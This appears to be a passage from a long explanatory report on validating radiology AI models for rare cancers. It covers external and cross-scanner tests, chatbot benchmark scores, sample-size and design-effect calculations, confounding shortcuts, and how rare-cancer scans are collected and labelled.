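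Even the loss of sensitivity is uncertain. All the intervals for sensitivity overlap widely, and when Alidina and colleagues analysed several study characteristics, the type of validation had no significant effect on it. The rows also contain different studies, so the gap between them doesn't measure the loss of any particular model. One row may include a model that distinguishes cholangiocarcinoma from one common liver cancer, and another a model with a harder task. The number of external studies is also unclear, because the review gives it as 12 in one place and eight in another.

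Common cancers show a similar pattern. In an older meta-analysis, *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, pooled sensitivity was 89% (87–91%) in internal tests and 83% (77–88%) in external ones, while specificity was 83% (78–86%) and 85% (73–92%). The internal and external results again come from different studies. Still, nothing in the two reviews suggests that models for this rare cancer lose much more accuracy at new hospitals than models for common ones. But both reviews cover models built specifically for the cancer in question. A general chest or liver model whose training data included only a handful of cases of a rare cancer could do much worse.

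### The same patients on different scanners

A new hospital usually has both different scanners and different patients, so a lower score there doesn't show which caused the drop. The cleanest way to isolate the scanner's effect is to scan the same people on different scanners.

Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tested a model that detects prostate cancer on MRI by comparing its results on outside and in-house scans of the same 210 patients. According to the NCI, the patients arrived with scans from community hospitals, private practices or academic centres, and were then scanned again in-house. The outside scans came from more than 20 types of scanner and several manufacturers. The model's performance in detecting lesions and identifying cancer differed by 16–20% between the in-house and outside scans.

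That is a large gap for a comparison that uses the same patients. Pairing also lets testers look at individual tumours. Suppose each of 100 patients has one tumour, and the model finds 85 on the in-house scans and 70 on the outside ones. It might have found 20 tumours only on the in-house scans and five only on the outside scans. A radiologist can then compare the two images of each of these 25 tumours to look for what changed, which isn't possible when the two sets of scans come from different patients.

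But the scans differed in more than the make of scanner. The outside hospitals may also have used different scanning protocols, image quality varied widely, and some tumours may have grown between the two scans. The 210 patients were also spread over more than 20 types of scanner, an average of only about ten per type, which is too few to rank the scanners.

A hospital can further narrow down the cause of a drop in accuracy when it upgrades its scanner's software. If the machine, protocol and referral pattern stay the same, scans from the months before and after the upgrade differ mainly in how the software builds the image. If the scanner stores its raw data, the hospital can make a better comparison by building images from the same scan with both software versions, which keeps the patient, tumour and moment of scanning identical. Comparing scanner makes across different patients, as in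 the Japanese study of mediastinal tumours, gives weaker evidence, because one make may happen to have scanned more of the large tumours that the model outlines best.

Foundation models are the newer models most likely to make tests on unseen hospitals, scanners and populations unnecessary, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they do. These models learn general features from large and often unlabelled collections before developers adapt them to particular tasks. Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 studies of such models published up to March 2026. They work at Quibim, an imaging company, and see promise in the approach, but they found that researchers reported tests across centres and scanners inconsistently. The training data are also less varied than the term "foundation model" suggests, since 39 of the studies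 used a single type of imaging and 34 covered a single part of the body.

### Different patients

When the neck fracture model in Suleman and colleagues' review was tested on a group of older trauma patients instead of a standard dataset, its sensitivity barely changed, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. That raises the number of false alarms from 60 to 300 per 1,000 patients without a fracture.

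A badly placed cut-off is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one set too low would normally have caught more fractures too, and sensitivity rose by only one point. The model seems to have given healthy older necks scores closer to those of fractured ones. Suleman and colleagues suggest age-related changes in anatomy or differences in scan quality as possible reasons. They describe the study as having 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. If the 70% comes from those 50 healthy patients, the exact 95% confidence interval is 55% to 82%, which is wide but excludes 94%.

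As the two suggested reasons show, a test on new patients can easily become a test of new scanners too. Suppose a brain tumour model was trained on adults at a hospital in the United States. If testers run it on children at the same hospital, with the same machines and protocols, and the Dice score drops, the likely causes are the children's anatomy and their different mix of tumours. If they run it on adults in Nigeria instead, the scanners, the protocols and the stage at which patients reach a hospital may all differ from those in the training data.

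The testers can still investigate the cause by lowering the resolution of the American scans to match the Nigerian ones and running the model again. If the score drops about as much as it did on the Nigerian scans, image quality is enough to explain the loss, and better scans might fix it. If the score hardly changes, the testers should look for the cause in the tumours and the patients. They could also compare the model's scores on Nigerian and American patients with tumours of similar size and type, if both groups are large enough.

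Models can also detect patient characteristics unrelated to the disease. Suleman and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues on models that can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Models that relied less on such demographic cues tended to keep more of their accuracy in new populations. Internal testing can't detect this reliance if the cue works equally well in the test scans.

### When the best average model is worse for many patients

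Hospitals comparing several models usually prefer the most accurate one. This is sensible on average, because models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because, when each model's two accuracies are plotted against each other, the points fall roughly along a rising line.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the pattern can reverse for large parts of the new data. In a January 2026 MIT News article about the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that performs best on average could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data. This range does not measure the share of patients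 whom a typical medical model fails.

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on images from four public collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They then recorded which of 71,433 new images from a fifth collection each model got right. An algorithm called OODSelect searched for subsets of the new images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. The researchers checked each subset on models not used in the search.

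Across all the new chest X-rays, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 (on a scale from −1 to 1), so models that did better on familiar data generally did better on the new X-rays too. On a subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on familiar data generally did worse on these images. This subset is the 75% in the quotation (the exact share is 77%).

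The researchers repeated the search on six other tests and recorded the largest subset in each with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The 6% comes from a test on sketches of everyday objects. The other shares were 25% for wildlife photographs, 30% for ordinary photographs, 50% for online comments, and 25% and 40% for microscope images of tissue from two hospitals. The range therefore covers seven very different tests. Only three are medical, and only the chest X-ray test uses radiology scans.

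"Worst" is also stronger than the measurement. A negative correlation means that better models tend to do worse on the subset, possibly by a small amount. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on familiar scans, and a new hospital tries both on 1,000 scans:

| | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 750 scans in the subset | 600 (80%) | 615 (82%) |
| 250 other scans | 240 (96%) | 190 (76%) |
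| All 1,000 scans | 840 (84%) | 805 (80.5%) |

Model A is worse on 75% of the scans, but only by two points, and it is still the better choice overall. This doesn't mean that it gets 75% of patients wrong.

The algorithm chose the subset by looking at which images the models got right, so a doctor couldn't have picked out the same patients in advance. Two checks suggest that the subsets are more than a by-product of the search. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets, and it was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The chest X-ray subset also differed from the full set in recognisable ways. For example, "other" pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were more common in the subset (68% against 61%). In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues say only that the reassuring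 overall pattern "can be" a result of pooling dissimilar cases, whereas they wrote in an earlier version that it often is.

None of this concerned a rare cancer. But a rare cancer affects the average even less than these large subsets do, so a hospital that cares about a particular rare cancer has to compare the models on that cancer directly.

### General-purpose models on difficult diagnoses

Doctors and patients also show scans to general-purpose chatbots. Comparing "internal" and "external" scores makes little sense for these models, because outsiders rarely know which images the developers used for training. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that combine images and text, the reversal disappeared, but they declined to call the models robust because the public test images might have been in the training data. A private set of new cases avoids this problem.

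Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, built a test set of 50 difficult CT, MRI and X-ray images. They asked readers for the single most specific diagnosis for each image and gave half a point for a partly correct answer. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% (95% interval 75–90%) and four trainees averaged 45% (39–52%). The best AI model, GPT-5, scored 30% (20–42%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

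These scores are for hard cases rather than strictly rare ones. Both radiologists who chose the images had to have seen each condition within the previous five years. The set also covers many conditions besides cancer, and it can't provide a detection rate for any rare tumour.

The same group, CRASH Lab, soon reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that a newer Google model had overtaken the trainees on the same 50 cases. The trainees' overall score of 45% is an uncertain benchmark, though, because Datta and colleagues also published separate trainee scores of 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays, which average about 56% when weighted by the number of cases.

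The models ranked differently on a larger set of cases. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) includes 679 radiology cases, on which GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort scored 0.309 (0.275–0.345), Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.256 (0.224–0.290) and Gemini 3 Pro 0.215 (0.184–0.246). The intervals for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro don't overlap. The gap between those two was wider on 114 cancer cases, where GPT-5 scored 0.360 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.167. A model that leads on one set of difficult cases may therefore trail on another. All three models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how their successors would perform.

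RadLE 2.0 tested more recent models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer now includes a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" is allowed. Human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, which included Claude Fable, scored 758, or 77% of the human score. This figure can't be compared with the 30% from 2025 to measure progress, because the new points depend on confidence as well as accuracy. Many models gave wrong findings with full confidence, which is particularly dangerous with a rare cancer because the doctor reading the answer may never have seen a case.

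### Losses differ between hospitals, and bad results may go unpublished

A hospital can learn little about its own loss from the average. Suppose a model loses 5 points of sensitivity on average at new hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them. If the losses follow a bell curve, about one hospital in six loses more than 10 points, and another one in six loses nothing. Sites also differed in Salaudeen and colleagues' work, where 944 models did the same task on microscope images of tissue from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. The subset on which better models did worse covered 25% of the images from one hospital and 40% from the other.

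Testers need enough cases from each hospital to see this variation. In Takemura and colleagues' external test, each hospital supplied only about 1.4 scans on average. Including many hospitals makes the average result more representative, but with so few scans from each, testers can't tell whether the model failed at any particular one.

The published averages may also be too favourable. A summary of the 2022 review by the Radiological Society of North America lists possible publication bias among its limitations, and Yu and colleagues could include only algorithms with published external results. Suppose researchers test 100 models externally and 30 of them have a substantial drop. If half of those 30 results are published, along with 90% of the other 70, readers will see 15 substantial drops among 78 published results, or 19% instead of 30%.

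Nearly all of these tests were also retrospective, so researchers selected the scans from archives after the diagnosis was known. All 20 cholangiocarcinoma studies and all six studies in Suleman and colleagues' review were retrospective. Only three of the 83 studies in the 2022 review collected any data prospectively, by enrolling patients as they arrived.

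## How many patients, hospitals and scanners does a test need?

The numbers needed depend on what testers want to learn. Measuring a model's sensitivity for one rare cancer to within five percentage points takes a few hundred cases, while detecting that it misses half the tumours on one make of scanner takes a few dozen. The calculations below use assumed figures for an imaginary collection.

| Input | Assumed value |
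|---|---|
| True sensitivity of the model | 85% |
| Acceptable margin of error, at 95% confidence | 5 points either way |
| Incidence of the cancer | 0.5 per 100,000 people a year |
| Hospitals taking part | 30 |
| People served by each hospital | 1 million |
| Share of patients with a usable scan | 40% |
| Cases per hospital | about 10 |
| Correlation between cases from one hospital (ρ) | 0.05 |

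### Cases for a single estimate

If a model finds a share *p* of all tumours and testers try it on *n* independent cases, the measured sensitivity will typically miss *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Setting that distance equal to the acceptable margin *d* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

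With *p* = 0.85 and *d* = 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196 cases. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues give an equivalent formula in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (2025). They suggest an interval no wider than 0.1 in total, which is the same 0.05 either way, but acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of cases needed to 784. The number also depends on the assumed sensitivity, *p*. At the original 5-point margin, a sensitivity of 95% would require 73 cases and one of 75% would require 289. Most models score lower at new hospitals, so it's safer to plan with a value below the developer's own figure.

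All 196 patients must have the cancer. Whittle and colleagues divide 196 by the prevalence to get the total number of scans. If one chest CT in 10,000 shows the cancer, a sample of consecutive scans would need almost two million scans, so testers search archives by diagnosis instead.

For outlines, the variance of the Dice score across cases replaces *p*(1 − *p*). If the standard deviation is 0.15, measuring the average Dice score to within 0.03 takes 97 cases. These formulas assume that a 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked this on 12 outlining and 12 classification tasks, with 19 models for each kind of task. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the measure, the task and the way of averaging. For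 very small groups, the exact intervals described earlier are safer.

### Cases from the same hospital

Patients at one hospital share its scanners, protocols and referral patterns, so a model tends to do well or badly on all of them together. Ten patients from one hospital therefore provide less information than ten from ten hospitals. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for this:

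design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases per hospital and ρ is the correlation between results from the same hospital. The hospital makes no difference if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, every case at a hospital gives the same result, so ten cases count as one. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, which raises the requirement from 196 cases to about 285.

At 85% sensitivity, even a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 means the model's true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. If the standard deviation were five points, ρ would be 0.02 and about 230 cases would be enough. If ρ were 0.10, the collection would need 372 cases.

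Testers seldom know ρ in advance. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial of computer support for family doctors, took 0.057 from an earlier study in which 84 doctors each diagnosed seven cases. *Taking a closer look*, a trial of a diagnostic app in urgent care, assumed 0.01. These values show that 0.05 is plausible, but they describe cases seen by one doctor or in one two-week period, not scans from one hospital. Because ρ is uncertain, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends using the number of independent units, here hospitals, as the main guide to sample size.

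The formula also implies a minimum number of hospitals, because a collection is never worth more than (number of hospitals)/ρ independent cases, however many cases each hospital supplies. Five hospitals are worth at most 100 independent cases, which is too few to reach the five-point margin. This limit applies to testers who want to generalise to other hospitals. The five hospitals can ignore it if they only want to know how the model performs on their own patients.

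Uneven contributions reduce the effective sample size further, and they are often a problem with rare cancers because specialist centres treat so many of the patients. Suppose one centre supplies 100 of the 285 cases and the other 29 hospitals share the rest. If every case counts equally, the design effect rises to 2.9 and the collection provides only as much information as 98 independent cases. Using just ten of the centre's cases would raise the effective sample size to about 153, even though the total would drop to 195. It's better to keep all 100 and give them less weight in the average.

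The same arithmetic applies to repeated images of one patient. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example from brain-wave recordings, in which 600 segments, 20 per person with a correlation of 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 112,120 public chest X-rays from the chest drain experiment came from 30,805 patients. The simplest solution is to take one scan per patient.

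### Years of records

For a cancer with 0.5 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a hospital serving a million people sees five patients a year. If 40% of them have a usable scan, the hospital can contribute two cases a year. Thirty hospitals of this size can contribute 60 a year, so collecting 285 cases requires 4.75 years of records from each.

Adding hospitals shortens the wait in two ways, because each year yields more cases and the design effect shrinks.

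| Hospitals | Cases needed | Cases per hospital | Years of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no number is enough | – | – |
| 10 | over 9,000 | over 900 | over 450 |
| 15 | 538 | 36 | 18 |
| 20 | 366 | 18 | 9 |
| 30 | 277 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 232 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 207 | 2 | 1 |

The row for 30 hospitals shows 277 cases rather than 285 because each hospital supplies slightly fewer than ten. Going from 15 hospitals to 30 reduces the records needed by over 13 years, while going from 50 to 100 reduces them by just over one. Each hospital adds paperwork and costs, so there is little reason to recruit far beyond 50 for this purpose.

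The same 30 hospitals would be too few for an even rarer cancer. Thymic carcinoma, at 0.733 cases per million people a year, would yield about nine usable scans a year, so collecting 285 cases would take 32 years. Decades-old scans are a poor guide to a model's performance today. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* warns that images from older scanners can differ too much from current practice to be suitable for a benchmark. For a cancer this rare, testers have to recruit more hospitals or accept a wider margin.

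They should also enlarge the target to cover patients with missing outcomes or predictions, as Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) advise in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. If 5% of the cases lack one or the other, the target rises from 285 to 300.

### What 285 cases can detect

Comparing two groups takes far more cases than measuring one. To tell sensitivity *p*₁ on one make of scanner from *p*₂ on another, each make needs about

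*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Telling 85% from 75% takes about 247 cases per make. *Taking a closer look* gives 335 per group for the same percentages because it uses 90% power. Telling 85% from 50% takes only about 25 cases per make.

The imaginary collection has 285 cases, far too few to detect the ten-point difference. The next table shows the effect of dividing the cases equally among different numbers of scanner makes, without accounting for the design effect.

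| Makes | Cases per make | Chance of detecting 85% against 75% | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | 56% | 13–14 points |
| 5 | 57 | 27% | 22 points |
| 10 | 28 | 15% | 32–33 points |

With five makes of scanner, a test would fail to detect a ten-point difference between two of them about three times out of four. A finding of "no significant difference between scanners" in a rare-cancer study is therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well on all of them. Rare-cancer collections can still reveal large failures. Even with ten makes, a test would probably show if the model missed half the tumours in scans from one of them.

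Scanner make is only one of the acquisition settings. Five makes, two slice thicknesses, and scans with or without contrast dye give 20 combinations, with about 14 cases each. If testers spread both slice thicknesses evenly over the makes and contrast settings, they can compare all 142 thin-slice scans with all 142 thick-slice ones, instead of comparing the combinations one by one. They can reuse the same cases to compare scans with and without contrast.

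*Comp2Comp* (2026) describes a real test with a similar design, for software that measures the aorta on CT. The developers collected scans from three sources in the United States and one in Brazil, and chose one scan per patient to balance slice size, contrast and scanner manufacturer across sites. Each site had to supply between 10% and 50% of the data. A pilot study of 32 patients suggested that 29 would be enough for the main measurement, but the developers aimed for at least 250 to examine subgroups as well.

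A test needs fewer patients if each one is scanned on both machines, as the National Cancer Institute did for prostate cancer. If the model finds a tumour on one machine's scan but not the other's in 20% of patients, about 155 patients are enough to detect a ten-point difference, compared with 494 in separate groups. However, few patients with a rare cancer have comparable scans from two machines.

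### When the scanner gives away the answer

Suppose hospital A, a cancer centre, supplies 100 scans with the cancer, all from one make of scanner, and hospital B supplies 100 healthy scans, all from another make. A model that ignores the tumours and flags every scan from the first make would get 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Collecting more scans in the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but the score still wouldn't measure how well the model detects tumours.

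This is confounding by site and scanner, and something close to it happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated the data behind several published models. The COVID-positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones came from a single US hospital. Models trained on these data did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. They had learned to use cues such as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the models' predictions shifted accordingly.

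Taking all the scans from one region didn't solve the problem. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on outside data, even though the positives and negatives came from the same region, but from different collections. Cropping out the markers wouldn't be enough either. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment, can also serve as shortcuts.

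To prevent this, testers can collect both cancers and controls from every combination of hospital and make:

| Source | Confounded layout | Crossed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, make 1 | 100 cancers | 25 cancers, 25 controls |
| Hospital A, make 2 | none | 25 cancers, 25 controls |
| Hospital B, make 1 | none | 25 cancers, 25 controls |
| Hospital B, make 2 | 100 controls | 25 cancers, 25 controls |

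In the crossed layout, the model that flags every scan from a make 1 scanner gets 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, which is no better than chance. So does a model that flags every scan from hospital A.

Crossing also reduces the number of patients needed to compare scanners. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, calculated the design effect for comparing two groups of patients spread over several centres. In their ten-centre example, with ρ at 0.10, it was 0.91 when every centre had a similar mix of the two groups and 4.28 when each centre had only one group. When the mix is similar everywhere, differences between hospitals affect both groups alike and largely cancel out.

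Their formula is for continuous measurements, so it is only a rough guide for tumours that a model either finds or misses. For the 30 hospitals, it suggests that telling 85% from 75% takes about 235 cases per make if every hospital uses both makes equally, and about 1,300 per make if 15 hospitals use only one make and 15 use only the other. Testers should therefore give priority to hospitals that own several makes. If a make is found only in single-make hospitals, they need cancers and controls from several of those hospitals.

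A scanner's technical settings may matter more than its make. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* used COVID-19 chest X-rays from two hospitals and three device manufacturers. Each device has a response function, which governs how it turns the X-rays it receives into brightness. Models generalized between the hospitals and between devices with the same type of response function, but not between devices with different types. Testers should record technical settings as well as the make so that they can check for such patterns later.

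### Choosing the controls

The best control scans are taken on the same machines as the cancer scans, around the same dates, and with the same protocol and contrast. Controls should also include patients with benign lumps or other tumours, since a model that can tell cancer from a healthy chest may still flag harmless cysts.

Controls should also be similar to the cancer patients in age and sex, so that a model gains nothing by recognising them. An external test may not reveal that a model relies on sex if the disease is more common in men at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as familiar ones.

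One control per cancer is usually enough to measure specificity. With 285 controls, a specificity of 95% and the same ρ, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Doubling the controls reduces it only to 2.5, because the extra scans come from the same 30 hospitals.

Before running the model, testers can check the finished test set by trying to predict which patients have cancer from the hospital, scanner make and scan date alone. If these predictions are better than chance, a model could also do better than chance without analysing the tumour.

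### Thirty-two hospitals, thirty-two chances of a false alarm

Suppose two more hospitals join the collection, and the testers check each of the 32 separately. Each hospital has ten cases, and the model's true sensitivity is 85% everywhere. At any given hospital, the model has about a 5% chance of finding six or fewer of the ten. The chance that this happens at one or more of the 32 is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, so the testers will probably report a problem at some hospital when there isn't one.

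The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. At the resulting threshold of 0.16%, a hospital is flagged only if the model finds four or fewer of its ten cases. This reduces the overall chance of a false alarm to about 4%, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. If the model's sensitivity at one hospital is only 50%, the uncorrected test will flag that hospital 83% of the time and the corrected test 38% of the time.

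With so few cases per hospital, estimating how much sensitivity varies across all the hospitals makes more sense than running 32 separate tests. If the AI finds the cancer in six of ten cases at one hospital, the testers can still inspect that hospital's scans or ask for more.

Results can be easy to overinterpret even after correction for multiple comparisons. *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) reanalysed a competition between models that outline brain tumours, using 2,178 cases from 25 hospitals that had supplied no training data. It compared one model with four rivals on three tumour regions, and all 12 comparisons favoured that model after a Bonferroni correction. But each result means only that the model did better more often than not at one or more hospitals. A separate analysis supported an advantage at four or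 more hospitals for ten of the 12. Dubey and Huo also caution that they chose the comparisons after the competition, whereas the correction assumes that researchers fix them in advance.

### Fixing the plan beforehand

A correction for multiple comparisons can't account for comparisons that nobody reports. Testers who try several cut-offs, several rules for what counts as a hit and a dozen subgroups can nearly always find a combination that makes the AI look good. Stopping early can also mislead. If testers check for a significant difference after each fifth of the cases and stop as soon as they find one, their chance of finding a difference where none exists rises from 5% to about 14%.

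A protocol written before anyone sees the scores prevents this. It should fix the version of the model, the cut-off, the main measure, the reasons for excluding a scan, the target number of cases and the subgroups. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) describes testing the locked, market-ready version on people who took no part in training or earlier studies. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist item on setting a minimum number of rare events in advance. For the imaginary collection, that could mean reporting a separate sensitivity only for scanner makes with at least 25 cancers.

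In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a device's labelling describe the performance criteria set in advance and give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The FDA also considers it generally appropriate to report results by site and by data collection equipment. It suggests disclosing limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, advises that test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data. None of these passages gives a minimum number of rare cases.

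*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome of interest, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion of more than 250 patients with the outcome and 250 without it to detect small but important differences. The imaginary collection would reach 100 cancers in 20 months of records, but its margin of error would be about seven points either way.

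Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. In their example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, measuring the AUC precisely takes 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorate. Checking calibration, or whether patients given a 20% risk deteriorate 20% of the time, takes 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. A cancer model that reports a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer also needs a calibration check, which may require more cases than measuring its sensitivity.

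For a rare cancer, the number of cases is often limited to what the archives hold. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating the expected precision from that number before paying for the data. Twelve hospitals with ten cases each would provide 120 cases, equivalent to about 83 independent ones. At 85% sensitivity, the margin of error would be nearly eight percentage points either way. That is too wide to confirm that the model meets a target of 80%, but narrow enough to rule out a sensitivity of 70%.

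## How are rare-cancer scans found, gathered and labelled?

Most collections of rare-cancer scans start from a list of confirmed diagnoses. Testers find these in pathology records or a cancer registry, fetch each patient's original scan, and note the scanner and settings that produced it. They then decide on the correct label for each scan, remove the unusable ones, and lock the set so that no developer can train on it. Takemura and colleagues did this for tumours of the anterior mediastinum, starting from the records of a single hospital.

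### Finding the cases

The National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo diagnosed 858 patients with these tumours between April 2000 and March 2024, or about 36 a year. The researchers kept adults with a pathology-confirmed diagnosis and a complete chest CT of usable quality. They dropped 147 patients, mostly for poor images, missing records or system errors, leaving 711.

One search was enough because 135 other hospitals had referred patients to the centre, many of whom already had a CT scan from the referring hospital. The researchers report approval from one ethics board, the centre's own, and patients could opt out. The drawback is referral bias, since the collection excludes patients who weren't referred to the centre in Tokyo.

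Where no single centre sees enough patients, each hospital has to run its own search. *Lessons Learned in Building Expertly Annotated Multi-Institution Datasets* (Kitamura, Prevedello and Colak, 2024) describes how this works in the yearly AI competitions of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The organisers recruit a doctor at each hospital who can introduce them to the IT and privacy staff. Local approvals may take several months. The organisers send out example queries so that every site looks for the same thing, and each hospital searches its radiology reports, often with language-processing software. A site may need several rounds of searching before its list of cases is good enough to export.

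Pathology records are a better starting point than radiology reports for finding scans of a rare cancer. A radiologist who sees a mass in front of the heart often can't tell which tumour it is, so the report may not name the cancer. A search of reports also misses tumours that the radiologist overlooked, which are valuable for testing a detection model. Pathology records include these patients if a later biopsy gave the diagnosis, and testers can look for an earlier scan where the tumour was missed. A cancer registry also covers patients who never reached a specialist centre, but it usually holds no images, so testers still have to trace each patient to a hospital.

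Kitamura and colleagues report that controls can take almost as long to find as cancers. Someone has to confirm that each control doesn't have the disease, which in mammography means a negative biopsy or negative follow-up. The Japanese researchers avoided this work by collecting no controls.

### Retrieving the original scan and its settings

Takemura and colleagues used one CT series (one set of images from an examination) per patient. They chose the referring hospital's original series over the centre's own when it was available. This rule gave the collection most of its variety, because the centre scans its patients on Canon machines, while the referring hospitals used five makes of scanner with 4 to 320 detector rows.

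The researchers set aside 164 scans from 121 referring hospitals for the external test. They randomly split the other 547 scans, which came from just 15 hospitals, into 485 for training and 62 for tuning. This was sensible because hospitals with only a scan or two add little to training but together make a broad test.

Retrieving scans is often slow. Some hospitals have software that exports scans in batches, while others have to extract them by hand. Older scans may be stored in backups, compressed in unusual formats. A large export can also destabilise the system that doctors use to view images, so Kitamura and colleagues advise running it at quiet times.

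The exported scans are often the wrong ones. The RSNA organisers frequently received chest scans for a collection of neck fractures, scans with contrast dye when they had asked for none, slices of the wrong thickness, and scans of patients with diseases they had meant to exclude. A short program can filter scans by the settings stored in each file, for example to keep only CT images with slices of 1 mm or less. But those settings are sometimes inconsistent, so a person still has to look at the images.

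De-identification can remove scan details that testers need. The RSNA's method rebuilds each file with only the fields on an approved list, then prints every distinct remaining value so that a person can check them. If the list omits scanner make and slice thickness, testers cannot later measure how the model performs by scanner or thickness. Testers should therefore agree on the list before any hospital exports scans. They should also leave out fields that reveal the diagnosis, such as an identifier that only cancer patients received.

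### Settling the diagnosis and the outline

A rare-cancer scan often needs two labels, the type of tumour and its outline. In the Japanese collection, the tumour type came from pathology. One reader drew the outline, and two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience in chest imaging, reviewed it. The readers settled disagreements by discussion.

The three readers worked in sequence instead of drawing independent outlines. The reviewers saw the first drawing before forming an opinion, so they may have accepted small errors that they wouldn't have made themselves. Takemura and colleagues also don't report how much the readers differed, which makes the model's Dice score of 0.82 hard to interpret. The model is almost as good as a second expert if two experts working separately would reach a Dice score of 0.85 with each other, but much worse if they would reach 0.95.

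RSNA competitions assign at least three readers to each test scan. Prospective readers first label a pilot batch of 10 to 20 cases, and those who don't meet the standard get feedback and try again. The organisers aim for about ten hours of work per reader, and labelling takes two to three months if nothing goes wrong.

In a competition on estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays, the reference standard was the average of six radiologists' estimates. The winning model's estimates differed from that average by about four months, and differed more from each individual radiologist's estimates. Kitamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the average was more accurate than any one reader. Averaging removes much of the random error, but not a mistake that all six readers share.

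The rule for combining readers' outlines also matters. For the test set of a pneumonia competition, the organisers kept only the area that all readers had marked. The test boxes were therefore consistently smaller than those in the training set, which a single reader had drawn, and competitors had to shrink their models' boxes to get the best scores.

A model's outline can get different Dice scores depending on which reference outline it is compared with. For example, two readers might each mark 1,000 voxels of a tumour and agree on 800 of them. If a model reproduces the first reader's outline exactly, its Dice score is 1.00 against the first reader, 0.80 against the second, 0.89 against the area both marked, and 0.91 against the area either marked.

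### How a wrong diagnosis distorts the score

Pathology is the best evidence for most tumours, but mistakes are more likely when the tumour is rare. A hospital serving a million people may go a year or more without seeing a thymic carcinoma, so its pathologists get little practice, and a specialist who reviews the same slides may give the tumour a different name. The names also change. The World Health Organization revised its classification of thymic tumours in 2021, near the end of the 24 years covered by the Japanese study, and Takemura and colleagues do not describe reviewing the older slides again.

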